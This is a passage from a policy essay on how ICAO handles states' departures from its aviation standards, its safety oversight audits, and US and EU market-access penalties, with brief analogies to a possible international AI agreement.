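Articles 33, 39 and 40 also cover only part of what the Annexes regulate. Airports, air traffic control, weather services and accident investigation do not produce a certificate that an aircraft carries abroad. A state could file a difference from every provision of the 2026 amendment on accident investigation, and its airlines would keep the right to have their certificates recognised. Foreign regulators would have to put pressure on the state in another way, such as by banning its airlines. An AI agreement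 that relied on recognition alone would face a similar limit, because a developer that serves foreign users over the internet may not need a certificate that their governments recognise.

Recognition also limits what stricter states can demand. Hungary requires 185 hours of its own pilots, but it cannot reject the licences of a foreign airline's pilots who qualified under a 150-hour rule that meets the Standard. It has some protection against its own citizens avoiding the stricter rule. Under Article 32, a state can refuse, for flights over its own territory, a licence that one of its nationals obtained in another country.

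### The rules that allow no differences

A state cannot use a difference to escape ICAO's rules on how aircraft fly over the high seas. Article 12 of the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* requires aircraft to obey local rules over a country's territory and rules established under the Convention over the high seas. The ICAO Council has classed the rules of the air in Annex 2 among these high-seas rules. They cover matters such as which aircraft gives way and which lights aircraft must show.

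Portugal's list of differences includes one on overtaking. ICAO's general rule is that an overtaking aircraft turns to the right, but Portugal applies a European rule that lets a glider overtaking another glider pass on either side. This difference is valid over Portugal, but a Portuguese glider over the open Atlantic would have to follow ICAO's rule.

When two aircraft meet over a country, both crews follow that country's law. No country's law covers the open ocean, so pilots there all need to follow the same rule. If each crew followed the rules of its home state, two aircraft on a collision course could turn towards each other.

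ICAO lets members opt out of its standards, except for the Annex 2 rules over the high seas. Once an amendment to those rules takes effect, it binds every member there, including those that disapproved it.

Even this core depends on national governments for enforcement, because each state is responsible for making its own aircraft comply and for prosecuting people who break the rules. The Convention also doesn't apply to military, customs and police aircraft, for which states promise only to pay due regard to the safety of civil aircraft when they write their rules. Article 12 concerns flight and manoeuvre, so a state can still file a difference about pilot training or aircraft design.

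Governments probably found it easier to give up the right to depart from ICAO's rules over the high seas because no state has sovereignty there. Over their own territory, they promised only to keep their rules uniform with ICAO's "to the greatest possible extent". AI laboratories and data centres are on national territory, so the high-seas rule is weak evidence that governments would accept an AI minimum without opt-outs. But it does suggest that states will accept a strict common rule where different rules would defeat its purpose.

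### How notification fails

The system depends on states knowing where their own rules differ from ICAO's standards, and many do not. According to ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019), safety and security audits showed that more than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO. The figure dates from 2013 or earlier, because the manual gives it as the reason for a study that ICAO reported to its Assembly that year.

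That report, ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, gives several causes. Most states that failed to meet their obligations had no procedure for finding differences, and 52 per cent of audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved. ICAO also amended its Annexes often, and some provisions could be read in more than one way, especially after translation. In some countries, aviation was a lower priority than health, education and poverty.

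ICAO was also late in publishing the notices. The Convention requires the Council to inform other states immediately, but in some instances the supplements to the Annexes containing the notices appeared an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable, with delays ranging from 8 to 45 months. ICAO acknowledged that the number of notices had grown and that it did not have enough staff to translate them into all its working languages. It also suggested that late publication may have discouraged states from reporting, since a notice that appears two years late is of little use to a pilot. Venezuela warned the same Assembly that inaccurate supplements could affect safety.

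ICAO introduced electronic supplements to shorten the delay. At first they contained only differences that states had entered and verified in EFOD, so they omitted states that still used paper or had not replied.

*Implementation of Annex 9* (Thaker 2018), a later presentation by an ICAO official, reports how many governments replied to ICAO's letters. ICAO had 191 members at the time. Annex 9 covers border formalities such as passports, not flight safety, so the counts may not hold for other Annexes.

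| What ICAO asked about Annex 9 | Date of letter | Members that replied |
|---|---|---|
| Whether passports that machines cannot read had expired | December 2012 | 164, by November 2017 |
| Views on a proposed amendment | November 2016 | 111 |
| Use of Interpol's database of lost and stolen travel documents | July 2017 | 64, by October 2017 |
| Compliance or differences after ICAO adopted an amendment | Several letters | Fewer than 50 |

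ICAO received the fewest replies to the letters in which it asks states to report differences between their practices and its standards. Thaker concluded that for many states ICAO did not know whether most of Annex 9 was in force. A missing reply may mean that a government complies and saw no need to write, that it does not comply, or that nobody checked.

Many more members, 86 per cent, replied to the passport question. It asked for a single fact, and ICAO had almost five years to collect the answers, whereas the Interpol count covers only three months. Seventeen governments admitted missing the deadline, and most reported how many old passports remained or when these would expire. Nepal, for example, had 1.5 million in circulation and expected the last to expire in 2020. Governments may be more willing to admit failures than the low response to amendment letters suggests, at least when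 ICAO asks a narrow question and keeps asking.

Newer evidence is less precise. ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) reports that officials from 15 European states attended a workshop in July 2025 on filing differences from Annex 9. They discussed tracking differences across government departments and preparing evidence for audits. If European administrations still need training in this, smaller ones elsewhere probably find it harder.

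### Do differences end?

Supporters can argue that differences keep weaker states in the organisation and show other governments where help is needed. Critics can reply that differences let those states stay below the minimum indefinitely. There is some evidence for both views.

It is reasonable to infer that Article 38 helps ICAO keep members, because a state that cannot meet a standard has little reason to leave when it can file a notice instead. Nobody can observe which governments would have left without it. Mongolia's list of differences for pilot and crew licensing, AIS Mongolia's *Annex 1*, contains a long run of entries marked only "Not implemented". Mongolia is still a member, and other governments can see many of the gaps. A uniform rule would have required it to change its law quickly, break the treaty or withdraw.

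The Mongolian list also shows that a notice can reveal little. These entries do not explain what Mongolia does instead or when it expects to comply, although ICAO asks for a reason and a date. The list covers the Annex only up to Amendment 173, while Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026) covers it up to Amendment 179.

Article 38 sets no expiry date for a difference. In its entry on explosive devices, Portugal promises a change to the European rules by the end of 2009. The list cites an EU regulation from 2012, so someone has revised it since then, but the promise remains. A foreign regulator cannot tell from the list whether the rules changed and nobody removed the entry, or the difference has continued for years past the deadline.

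Some governments file differences that they do not intend to end. ICAO sets a maximum age of 65 for airline pilots, but a witness told a parliamentary committee that Canada files a difference because its law does not allow age discrimination (openparliament.ca). Portugal reports that it cannot guarantee the confidentiality of accident investigation records because its courts can order their disclosure. These differences come from choices about national law, so money or training would not remove them.

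In the earlier example of ten states and a floor of 5, letting states report departures raised total protection only if able states did not use the same right to do less. ICAO's procedure has no test to prevent that. The state gives its own reason, and nobody has to approve it before the difference takes effect. The draft resolution in ICAO's 2013 paper directed the Council to analyse differences and encourage states to remove those that matter for safety, but it did not propose a deadline or a penalty. Rich states' lists of differences contain some departures that look like choices, but many concern definitions, so the lists do not show that able states widely abuse the right.

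Total protection would be the same whether or not states 3 and 4 in the example reported falling below the floor. But if they didn't report it, the other members would not know which states needed help or whose certificates they could refuse. For risks that depend on the weakest state, they might also overestimate the lowest level of protection.

Ratification makes legal duties clear, because ICAO's records show which states an amendment to the Convention binds. A new Standard also binds a government that does not reply to ICAO's letter about it, but its silence does not show whether it complies. ICAO asks governments to confirm compliance as well as to report differences. If they all replied, silence would no longer be mistaken for compliance.

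## How ICAO audits its members' safety oversight

ICAO can send auditors to find out how well a government supervises aviation, even when that government does not answer ICAO's letters. It has sent them since 1999 under the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 members, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The exceptions were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. For Afghanistan and Iraq, the auditors examined only documents.

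### How the audits became universal and public

Members created the audits by a resolution of the ICAO Assembly, so no state had to ratify a change to the Chicago Convention. The resolution required ICAO to carry out "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" safety audits of every member. The audits first covered three Annexes to the Convention, on pilot and crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004) describes these as the most "exportable" parts of aviation. A pilot licensed in one country flies in many others, so every government has an interest in how well the others supervise their pilots and airlines.

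The Assembly later decided to add the Annexes on air traffic services and airports to the audits from 2004. While preparing, ICAO found that the rules in those two Annexes depended on rules in several others, so auditing one Annex at a time would be slow and expensive. It postponed the expansion by a year, and since 2005 its audits have covered all the safety-related Annexes together. The proposed budget was 8.6 million dollars for three years, about what auditing the original three Annexes had cost. ICAO planned to visit every state at least once in six years.

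Publishing the results was harder. At a conference of national aviation chiefs in Montreal in March 2006, six African states, Panama and Cuba argued that governments should share the results among themselves but keep them from the public, because bad results could hurt their airlines and tourism. ICAO Council president Assad Kotaite offered them two years to improve their oversight before publication. He added that 24 states had already agreed and that an ICAO official was waiting in his office to sign up the rest. Within half an hour, states that had spoken against publication were supporting it, according to FlightGlobal (2006). Many of them also asked for help paying for improvements, and the World Bank and the European Commission replied that they would support only states that accepted disclosure.

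About 70 states had authorised publication of their audit results by the end of the 2006 conference of directors general of civil aviation, according to ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006). ICAO set a deadline of 23 March 2008 and promised to name the states that missed it. A government could still withhold consent, but other governments and travellers would know that it had.

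The agreement did not require governments to disclose much. Rosenkrans (2008) reported in *Going Public Again* that most countries chose to release a one-page chart of their results instead of the full audit report.

By the end of 2010 ICAO had audited 93 per cent of its members, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. But the fixed audit cycle showed ICAO each state's oversight only once every few years, and it treated countries with little air traffic much like those with a lot. After a two-year transition, ICAO switched to continuous monitoring in January 2013. It now collects information from states and other organisations all the time, and chooses which states to visit based on earlier results, traffic volume and progress in correcting known problems.

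Under continuous monitoring, ICAO conducts few full audits. ICAO (2025) lists 36 for 2022 to 2024, or 12 a year. At that rate, auditing all 193 members would take about 16 years. In 2004 ICAO planned to do it in six. The number of audits rose from 10 in 2022 to 15 in 2024 as the programme recovered from the pandemic. ICAO relies heavily on experts lent by governments, and says that demand for audits and related work exceeds what its own staff can do.

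### How auditors arrive at a score

Before a visit, the state fills in a questionnaire about its aviation activity and a checklist of its compliance with each Annex. ICAO uses these documents to decide how long the audit will last and how many auditors to send. The auditors then work through a standard list of protocol questions. The 2020 edition, which ICAO used for its 2022 to 2024 audits, contained 790 questions.

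Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. Five concern what a state sets up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with staff and money, trained technical personnel, and guidance and tools for inspectors. The other three concern what the state does with them: licensing and certification, continuing surveillance of licence and certificate holders, and resolving safety problems.

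Each question also belongs to one of eight audit areas, namely legislation, the organisation of the authority, licensing and training, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and airports. A question about whether the state regularly inspects its certified airports, for example, counts towards both surveillance and airports.

The state must produce evidence that it complies. If ICAO cannot obtain enough, it marks the question "not satisfactory" and issues a finding describing the deficiency. A finding may rest on the Convention, a Standard, or ICAO's guidance and general good practice in the industry, so auditors can mark a state down for ignoring advice that does not legally bind it.

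The state then draws up a corrective action plan. To close a finding, it must resolve every deficiency the finding describes, and ICAO must verify the evidence. ICAO can usually do this by checking documents at its headquarters when the finding concerns a missing law or procedure. For findings about practice, such as whether inspections take place, it generally sends a team on a "coordinated validation mission".

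ICAO summarises the answers in a percentage called effective implementation (EI):

EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Suppose a state neither designs nor builds aircraft, so 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to it. If it answers 490 of the other 700 satisfactorily, its EI is 490 ÷ 700, or 70 per cent. If it corrects 35 findings, its EI rises to 525 ÷ 700, or 75 per cent. If it also fixes two of the three deficiencies in each of 35 further findings, its score does not change, because each answer is marked either satisfactory or not.

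The formula gives every question the same weight, although a shortage of airline inspectors matters more than an untidy procedure for amending regulations. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, which cover matters that significantly affect operational safety. It asks states that score low on these questions to act urgently.

### Supervision and the safety of airlines

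ICAO audits the government authorities that supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control providers, not those organizations themselves. A low score is a reason to doubt that anyone is checking a country's airlines properly, but it does not show that a particular airline is dangerous, because an airline can be more or less careful than its national authority requires. An AI audit that followed this approach would test the regulator, not the AI models.

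ICAO issues a stronger warning, called a significant safety concern, when a state lets an airline or other holder of an authorisation keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO gives all its members the technical details so that they can decide how to protect themselves. It tells the public that a concern "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency", because ICAO is reporting a failure of supervision and has not inspected the airline itself. Travellers may find this distinction hard to use, since ICAO refers questions about particular airlines to the travel advice of national or regional authorities.

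At the end of 2024, nine significant safety concerns were open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Eight dated from 2022 or later and one from 2018. From 2022 to 2024, ICAO identified eleven concerns and confirmed that states had resolved five, including some older ones. Russia is a large aviation country, so its inclusion suggests that a lack of resources is not the only cause of such concerns.

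ICAO can also send a state a mandatory information request, which the state must answer under its memorandum of understanding with ICAO. If the answer is late or incomplete, ICAO can issue a finding or even a significant safety concern. It sent four such requests between 2022 and 2024, and all four states answered satisfactorily.

An audit still needs the host government's cooperation, and some governments postpone theirs. Between 2022 and 2024, ten audits and related activities did not go ahead as planned because states asked to postpone them. In 2025 alone there were seven such postponements, while ICAO completed 20 activities, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). In ICAO's separate audit programme for aviation security, states asked to postpone about 30 per cent of the audits planned for 2022 to 2024.

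ICAO now asks for at least 120 days' notice of a postponement and invites states that give less to repay the costs it cannot recover. It can also respond to a postponement with a mandatory information request, followed if appropriate by a significant safety concern. This threat is sensible because governments that expect a bad result would otherwise gain the most from delay.

### What the scores show

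ICAO has published two averages for the end of 2024, 68.67 per cent in its three-yearly report and 67.71 per cent in its paper for the 2025 Assembly. They probably differ because they cover different groups of states. The report's average covers the 159 states that had taken part in at least one activity under continuous monitoring, while the Assembly paper's average appears alongside the 187 states that ICAO has ever audited. If the Assembly paper's average covers all 187, the other 28 states average about 62 per cent, on results that predate continuous monitoring.

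The average for 2025 was 69 per cent, according to ICAO's July 2026 news release on its latest Safety Report. At the end of 2024, 133 of the 187 audited states had reached at least 60 per cent, and 86 had reached at least 75 per cent.

The table gives the average scores of the 159 states for each critical element.

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
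| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Authority, staff and funding | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Average scores rose by 9.6 points for the five elements that a state sets up, but by only 3.7 for the three that it has to carry out. Resolving safety issues was the weakest element in 2024, at 57.14 per cent, and had improved least. In West and Central Africa, the score for aviation law rose from 68 to 83 per cent, while resolving safety issues went from 29 to 36. Inspectors have to find problems every year and make airlines correct them, whereas a parliament can pass a law once. About 40 per cent of states have no working procedure for fining, restricting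 or suspending an airline that fails to correct a problem in time.

The audits also show that states' practice can lag far behind a rising standard. ICAO adopted rules on fatigue among air traffic controllers in 2016, and they became applicable in 2020 through tacit acceptance. By the end of 2024, 52 per cent of states had set limits under these rules, and 30 per cent could show that they monitored them.

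Accident investigation is the weakest of the eight audit areas, at 56.1 per cent. Only 44 per cent of states have an independent investigation authority, and the rest lack the law or organisation to guarantee investigators unrestricted access to evidence. Amendment 20, on investigators' independence, therefore builds on requirements that most members do not yet meet. States have made more progress on notifying differences. Over 60 per cent of audited states now have an effective system for it, compared with fewer than 30 per cent in the audits that ICAO cited in 2013.

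### Repeat audits and Nigeria's score

For audits since 2014, ICAO compared each state's latest result with its previous one. Scores rose by an average of 20.76 points in 50 cases and fell by an average of 15.34 points in 39. The average change across all cases was a rise of 4.94 points, and ICAO concludes that states tend to improve with every new audit. This is a generous reading, since about 44 per cent of the repeat audits ended in a lower score.

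The recent figures are less encouraging. The Assembly paper reports that in the audits of 2022 to 2024, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by an average of 16.98 points, for an overall average fall of about 0.2 points. A state's score may drop because experienced inspectors have left, because its regulations have fallen behind new Standards, or because the auditors now ask harder questions. The averages do not separate these causes.

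Scores can rise between audits because of validation missions, which check whether a state has corrected its earlier findings and so usually raise its score or leave it unchanged. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in its 2023 audit. Its authorities then analysed the causes of the failures and carried out ICAO-approved corrective action plans. After a validation mission from 15 to 22 April 2026, its score was 91.45 per cent, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). If about 700 questions applied to Nigeria, it must have closed roughly 150 findings in under three years.

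That is fast by international standards, since in 2025 ICAO identified 2,862 findings across all states and closed 985. But Nigeria's 2023 score came from a full audit, while its 2026 score came from a mission that concentrated on what it had got wrong. The new score might therefore not reflect any weakening of oversight in areas where Nigeria passed in 2023. A full audit in a few years would be a better test of whether the improvement lasts.

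### Questions that get harder

ICAO can change the number and content of the questions, and it recalculates every state's score after each revision, so a state can lose points without doing anything differently. The state in the earlier example had 525 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions, an EI of 75 per cent. If ICAO adds 50 questions that apply to the state, and it can answer only 15 of them satisfactorily, its EI falls to 540 ÷ 750, or 72 per cent.

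The 2024 edition of the questions incorporates amendments to the Annexes, so when ICAO tightens a Standard, the audits eventually test the tighter version. ICAO published the edition in late 2024 for audits starting after 1 July 2025, which gave states more than eight months to prepare. ICAO also added questions on safety management, which means finding and controlling risks before they cause accidents instead of only checking compliance with rules. It tried out these questions first, and those on how states supervise safety management by airlines and other companies took effect on 1 August 2026.

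ICAO previously tried assessing safety management in more detail, by rating the maturity of the state safety programmes in Singapore, Italy, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Australia and Czechia. It now covers safety management in its ordinary audit, where auditors mark each answer as satisfactory or not satisfactory. These marks are easier to compare between states, but they depend more on the auditor's judgement of what is good enough. ICAO trained more than 110 auditors for the change and taught them to distinguish processes that people use from those that exist only on paper.

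This arrangement suits a minimum that rises over time. If a government made no changes after a good audit, its score would fall as the questions were updated to match new Standards, and it would have to explain the fall at home and abroad. The drawback is that average scores from different years are not exactly comparable. If the questions have become harder since 2014, states have improved by more than the published rise of about six points suggests.

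The advantage also depends on ICAO returning often enough to ask the new questions. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the audit programme in 2026, sees a need to explore time limits for old audit results, although ICAO has made no decision. A time limit would stop a state from relying on a good score for a decade or more. But at 12 full audits a year, many scores would expire before auditors could return.

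### Whether the audits prevent accidents

For the programme's 25th anniversary, ICAO compared the number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024 with a projection, made by applying the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic. The actual number declined even though the projected number rose with traffic. ICAO attributes the improvement to the audits and other factors, including better technology and growing concern about safety.

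Choosing the lowest rate was cautious, because an average rate would have made the gap wider. But the projection assumes that without the audits the accident rate would never have fallen below its lowest earlier level. Aircraft, warning systems and pilot training were all improving and would have kept improving. The 187 audited states supervise 99 per cent of international air traffic, and the few states that ICAO has never audited are too small and unusual to serve as a comparison group.

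A second approach is to ask whether states with better results have fewer accidents. According to Flight Safety Foundation, an ICAO safety report from around 2011 found a correlation between effective implementation and accident rates. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) examined the question independently, using a regression method suited to counts of rare events, and found that fatalities were related to a state's compliance with international standards, but also to its GDP and population.

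The link with GDP makes the result hard to interpret. A rich country can pay inspectors well enough to keep them, and its airlines can buy newer aircraft and train their pilots better. It would probably have good oversight and few accidents even if ICAO had never audited anyone. Traffic also complicates the comparison, since a country with ten times as many flights has ten times as many chances of an accident. A regression can control for wealth and traffic, but a correlation between countries still does not show that a state that raises its score will have fewer crashes.

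Better evidence would come from following the same states over time to see whether accidents fall after scores rise, allowing for changes in traffic and income. But fatal accidents are now so rare that most states have none in most years, whatever their score. In 2025 airlines made about 38 million scheduled flights with larger aeroplanes and had four fatal accidents, down from ten in 2024. Deaths are an even less reliable measure. They rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025 because a single accident killed 260 people.

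In 2024, states averaged 76 per cent in the three technical areas that ICAO has audited since 1999 and 63 per cent in the three it added in 2005. ICAO suggests that the late start may have held the newer areas back, which would mean that repeated audits improve oversight. However, the older areas are licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, which most directly affect whether other governments accept a state's pilots and aircraft. States may have done better in them because other governments could bar their airlines, and the scores alone cannot separate that pressure from the effect of the audits.

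## Losing market access and getting help to catch up

ICAO imposes no fines, so countries enforce its standards largely by deciding which foreign airlines may land. Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there, so a country that many people want to visit can demand proof of safety. The United States has done this since 1992 and the European Union since 2006, and both judge safety by ICAO's standards.

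### How the United States rates other governments

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses the foreign authority that supervises an airline, not the airline itself. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a team of safety inspectors and a lawyer usually spends a week with the authority. Their checklist follows ICAO's eight critical elements of oversight, but covers only pilot and crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. The FAA can also use other reliable information, and may skip the visit if that information is good enough.

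The FAA gives a country Category 1 only if it satisfies all eight elements, and Category 2 otherwise, so a good average in ICAO's audits does not guarantee Category 1. Before publishing a result, the FAA invites a failing authority to final discussions, where the authority can present its plans for correcting the problems.

When a country is downgraded to Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing US flights but cannot add more, and airlines without US flights cannot start them. The country's airlines also cannot start new codeshares, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights under its own name. The freeze therefore hurts most where airlines want to grow in the US market, and has almost no effect in a country whose airlines have no interest in that market.

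### The European Union's list of banned airlines

*Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) lets the EU ban one airline or every airline that a particular country certifies. The European Commission judges airlines against the Chicago Convention, its Annexes and any applicable EU law. The evidence can come from inspections of parked aircraft at European airports, accident reports, bans by other countries, and checks by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, when a foreign airline applies to fly to the EU. The Commission must give an airline a hearing, although it can shorten the procedure in an emergency. It must lift the ban on an airline that has corrected its deficiencies if no other ground for a ban remains.

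After the June 2026 update, the EU was banning 154 airlines, according to the Commission press release in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose authorities the EU considers unable to supervise them properly, and 22 came from Russia. The other six were individual airlines from Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Two more, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, could fly to the EU only with certain types of aircraft.

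Suriname shows what the EU counts as evidence. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1144* (2025), EU experts who spent five days there in February 2025 found that parliament had not amended the aviation law since 2002. Inspectors therefore still lacked the power to enter facilities and see documents, which ICAO had identified as a problem in 2009. The government had updated most of its regulations in 2023 to match ICAO's latest amendments, but not the inspectors' manuals and checklists. The aviation authority also gave its inspectors no follow-up training because it had no budget for it. At that time the EU had a ban on one Surinamese airline, and by June 2026 it banned all of them.

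A country that wants to leave the list has to prove that its oversight works. Libya's authority reported more than 100 audits of its airlines in a year, but the Commission kept the ban because the authority gave too little detail about what the auditors found and what the airlines did about it. Armenia, on the list since 2020, submitted a plan that the Commission called "comprehensive and detailed", but the Commission still wanted to see results in practice. Armenia remained on the list in June 2026.

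The EU also lists airlines that do not fly to Europe, to warn travellers, according to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*. In a survey that the Commission published with the June update, only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book a listed airline. The effect on ticket sales is smaller than this suggests, since only 12 per cent check the list before they fly. Even so, ch-aviation's *Tanzania ends temporary measures after EU air ban* reports that Tanzania's authority introduced temporary measures to preserve air links after the EU banned all the country's airlines, so the authority evidently expected some disruption. A banned airline can return to Europe only by hiring aircraft with crews from an approved airline. It may even paint the aircraft in its own colours.

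### Thailand's nine years in Category 2

ICAO warned Thailand in March 2015 that its oversight fell short. Thailand did not make the required improvements within 90 days, and in June ICAO published a significant safety concern, its warning of an immediate risk, according to JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015). The FAA reassessed Thailand in July and reached a similar conclusion. After further talks with Thai authorities, the FAA moved the country to Category 2 in early December. The reasons were a shortage of technical officers and problems certifying airlines to carry hazardous goods, according to The Star's *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

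The FAA's downgrade of Thailand did not stop any flights, because Thai Airways had already dropped its only remaining US service, to Los Angeles through Seoul, in late October, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2* (2015). Srisamran and Kantaumong (2015), in *FAA has downgraded Thailand's aviation safety rating to Category 2*, an analysis for a Thai bank, expected the impact to be limited. Thai airlines did lose the chance to return to the United States or to sign codeshares with American carriers. They also lost opportunities closer to home, because countries such as South Korea align with the FAA's rating, according to The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025).

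Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017 and hoped for a better US rating by 2018, but did not get one until 2025. The FAA began a new assessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings that needed correction, according to CAPA's *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA* (2025). On 12 March 2025, the last day of the final visit, both sides signed a record that Thailand had resolved every finding, according to the Thai regulator, CAAT (2025). Thailand's transport ministry announced the Category 1 rating on 22 April, and the FAA confirmed it the next day. No airline was flying between the two countries at the time, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025).

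The order of events makes it hard to credit the US rating with Thailand's recovery. Thailand resolved ICAO's warning in two years, when its airlines had no US flights to protect. Because Bangkok is a regional hub, the government was probably more worried about trouble in nearby markets. The FAA cleared Thailand eight years after ICAO did, which may be because the American test was stricter, because the Thai government felt little urgency, or both.

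### Help for states that fall short

A ban gives a government a reason to improve but no money for inspectors. Suriname would still have no training budget after losing access to Europe, and its airlines would have less income to pay fees. Donors and international bodies therefore offer help alongside the penalties, as the ozone treaty does. EASA runs assistance projects in countries under an EU ban, and the Commission passes those countries' requests for more help to EU governments. The Commission also encourages donors to report their work through an ICAO partnership, so they can see who is helping whom. The FAA offers further support to countries that ask for it after an assessment.

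ICAO sends experts and manages projects for governments, usually at the governments' expense. The capacity of its Safety Fund (SAFE) depends on voluntary contributions.

Small states can also pool their inspectors. Six members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, including Dominica, Grenada and St Lucia, share one aviation authority. This saves each island from paying for specialists it could not keep busy, but it also links their ratings. All six were in Category 2 on 18 April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

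Kyrgyzstan offers the clearest comparison between a ban alone and a ban with assistance. The EU banned its airlines in October 2006, and their status did not change for more than 16 years. Contacts resumed in 2023, and EASA then began an assistance project that included a rehearsal of an EU inspection. The rehearsal revealed gaps in how Kyrgyz law incorporated rules from five ICAO Annexes. In June 2025 the Commission still found too little evidence of improvement. Kyrgyzstan then put every airline through recertification under a new air code and ended up with fewer active operators, according to The Times of Central Asia (2026). The EU lifted the ban in June 2026, although its inspectors still saw weaknesses in training and document control.

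The order of events fits the view that a penalty works better on a state that has the means to respond. But this is only one country, and the Kyrgyz government may have asked for help because it had already decided to reform.

### When banks apply the pressure

Anti-money-laundering rules rely on a similar threat, but private firms carry it out. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets these rules, has experts from other governments review each country's laws and practice. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses and a "blacklist" of the worst offenders. Banks and investors may decide that doing business with a grey-listed country is no longer worth the risk, even though grey-listing does not oblige banks to stop.

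Morse (2019), *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, is the best-known account of how this works and uses the FATF as its test case. Morse argues that a list changes policy through markets only if investors regard the organisation that issues it as a credible judge of governments and the countries it monitors are competing for capital. Banks and investors may then restrict a listed country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to comply.

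Other researchers doubt that FATF blacklists work through market pressure. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) question the market explanation in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a draft conference paper, based on their own results and their reading of earlier findings. The lists may still matter for other reasons. A government might reform to end an embarrassment, or because powerful allies insist.

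The effect is hard to measure because the FATF does not choose countries at random. A country with weak financial laws may attract little foreign capital even before it is listed, and its government may already be planning reforms when the listing comes. The disagreement still matters in practice, because a list will not move a state that needs no foreign money if the pressure comes from investors, but it might if the pressure comes from embarrassment or diplomacy.

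### Rich markets and poorer states

Critics can object that these systems let a few rich markets police everyone else. Twelve of the 16 countries under country-wide EU bans are African, and all 12 were still on the list in November 2026, according to THISDAYLIVE's *European Union Maintains Aviation Safety Restrictions on 12 African Countries* (2026). The other four are Afghanistan, Armenia, Nepal and Suriname. Experts from EU member states make up the committee that advises on bans. The EU leaves an EU airline's problems to that airline's own regulator, but bans every Tanzanian airline because of problems at Tanzania's regulator. A careful airline is banned with the rest unless it wins an exemption, as two Angolan operators have.

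Defenders reply that the penalties are based on published criteria. These come from standards that the listed countries accepted when they joined ICAO, and airlines can see the evidence and respond to it before the Commission decides. The EU's list also overlaps with ICAO's own warnings. At the end of 2024, ICAO had significant safety concerns about six states. By June 2026 the EU was banning all airlines from two of them, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, as well as 22 airlines from Russia and one from Zimbabwe. It banned none from the other two, Bhutan and Ecuador, but ICAO may have closed those concerns in the 18 months between the two lists.

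Published criteria still leave room for judgement. Bangladesh and the six Caribbean states were in the FAA's Category 2 in April 2025, but none was on the EU's list in June 2026. One failed element is enough for Category 2, while the Commission weighs each case on its merits. The enforcing country can also rewrite the procedure. The FAA changed its policy in September 2022, then suspended the changes after receiving questions about them and asked for public comment.

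The defence is therefore stronger against the charge that the bans are arbitrary than against the charge that they are one-sided. Sierra Leone and the United States have the same legal right to refuse each other's airlines, but Sierra Leone would mostly harm itself by using it.

### Why a state stays, and when the threat fails

In the earlier example, ten states have limits from 1 to 10. Suppose a state that leaves also loses access to foreign markets, and each state would accept two extra levels of strictness to avoid that loss. State 1 then stays until the floor passes 3, and state 2 until it passes 4.

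| Uniform floor | Members, no market penalty | Total protection | Members, with market penalty | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 8 | 40 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 | 6 | 42 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

The floor can now rise to 3 before anyone leaves, and a floor of 5 yields 40 units instead of 30. Help instead makes the rule easier to follow. If it reduces the burden by one level, state 2 also stays at a floor of 5, and the total reaches 45.

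The penalty must also apply to states that leave. In aviation it does, because the FAA and the EU test a country's oversight whether or not it belongs to ICAO. A government that withdrew would face the same tests and lose its right to have its certificates recognised.

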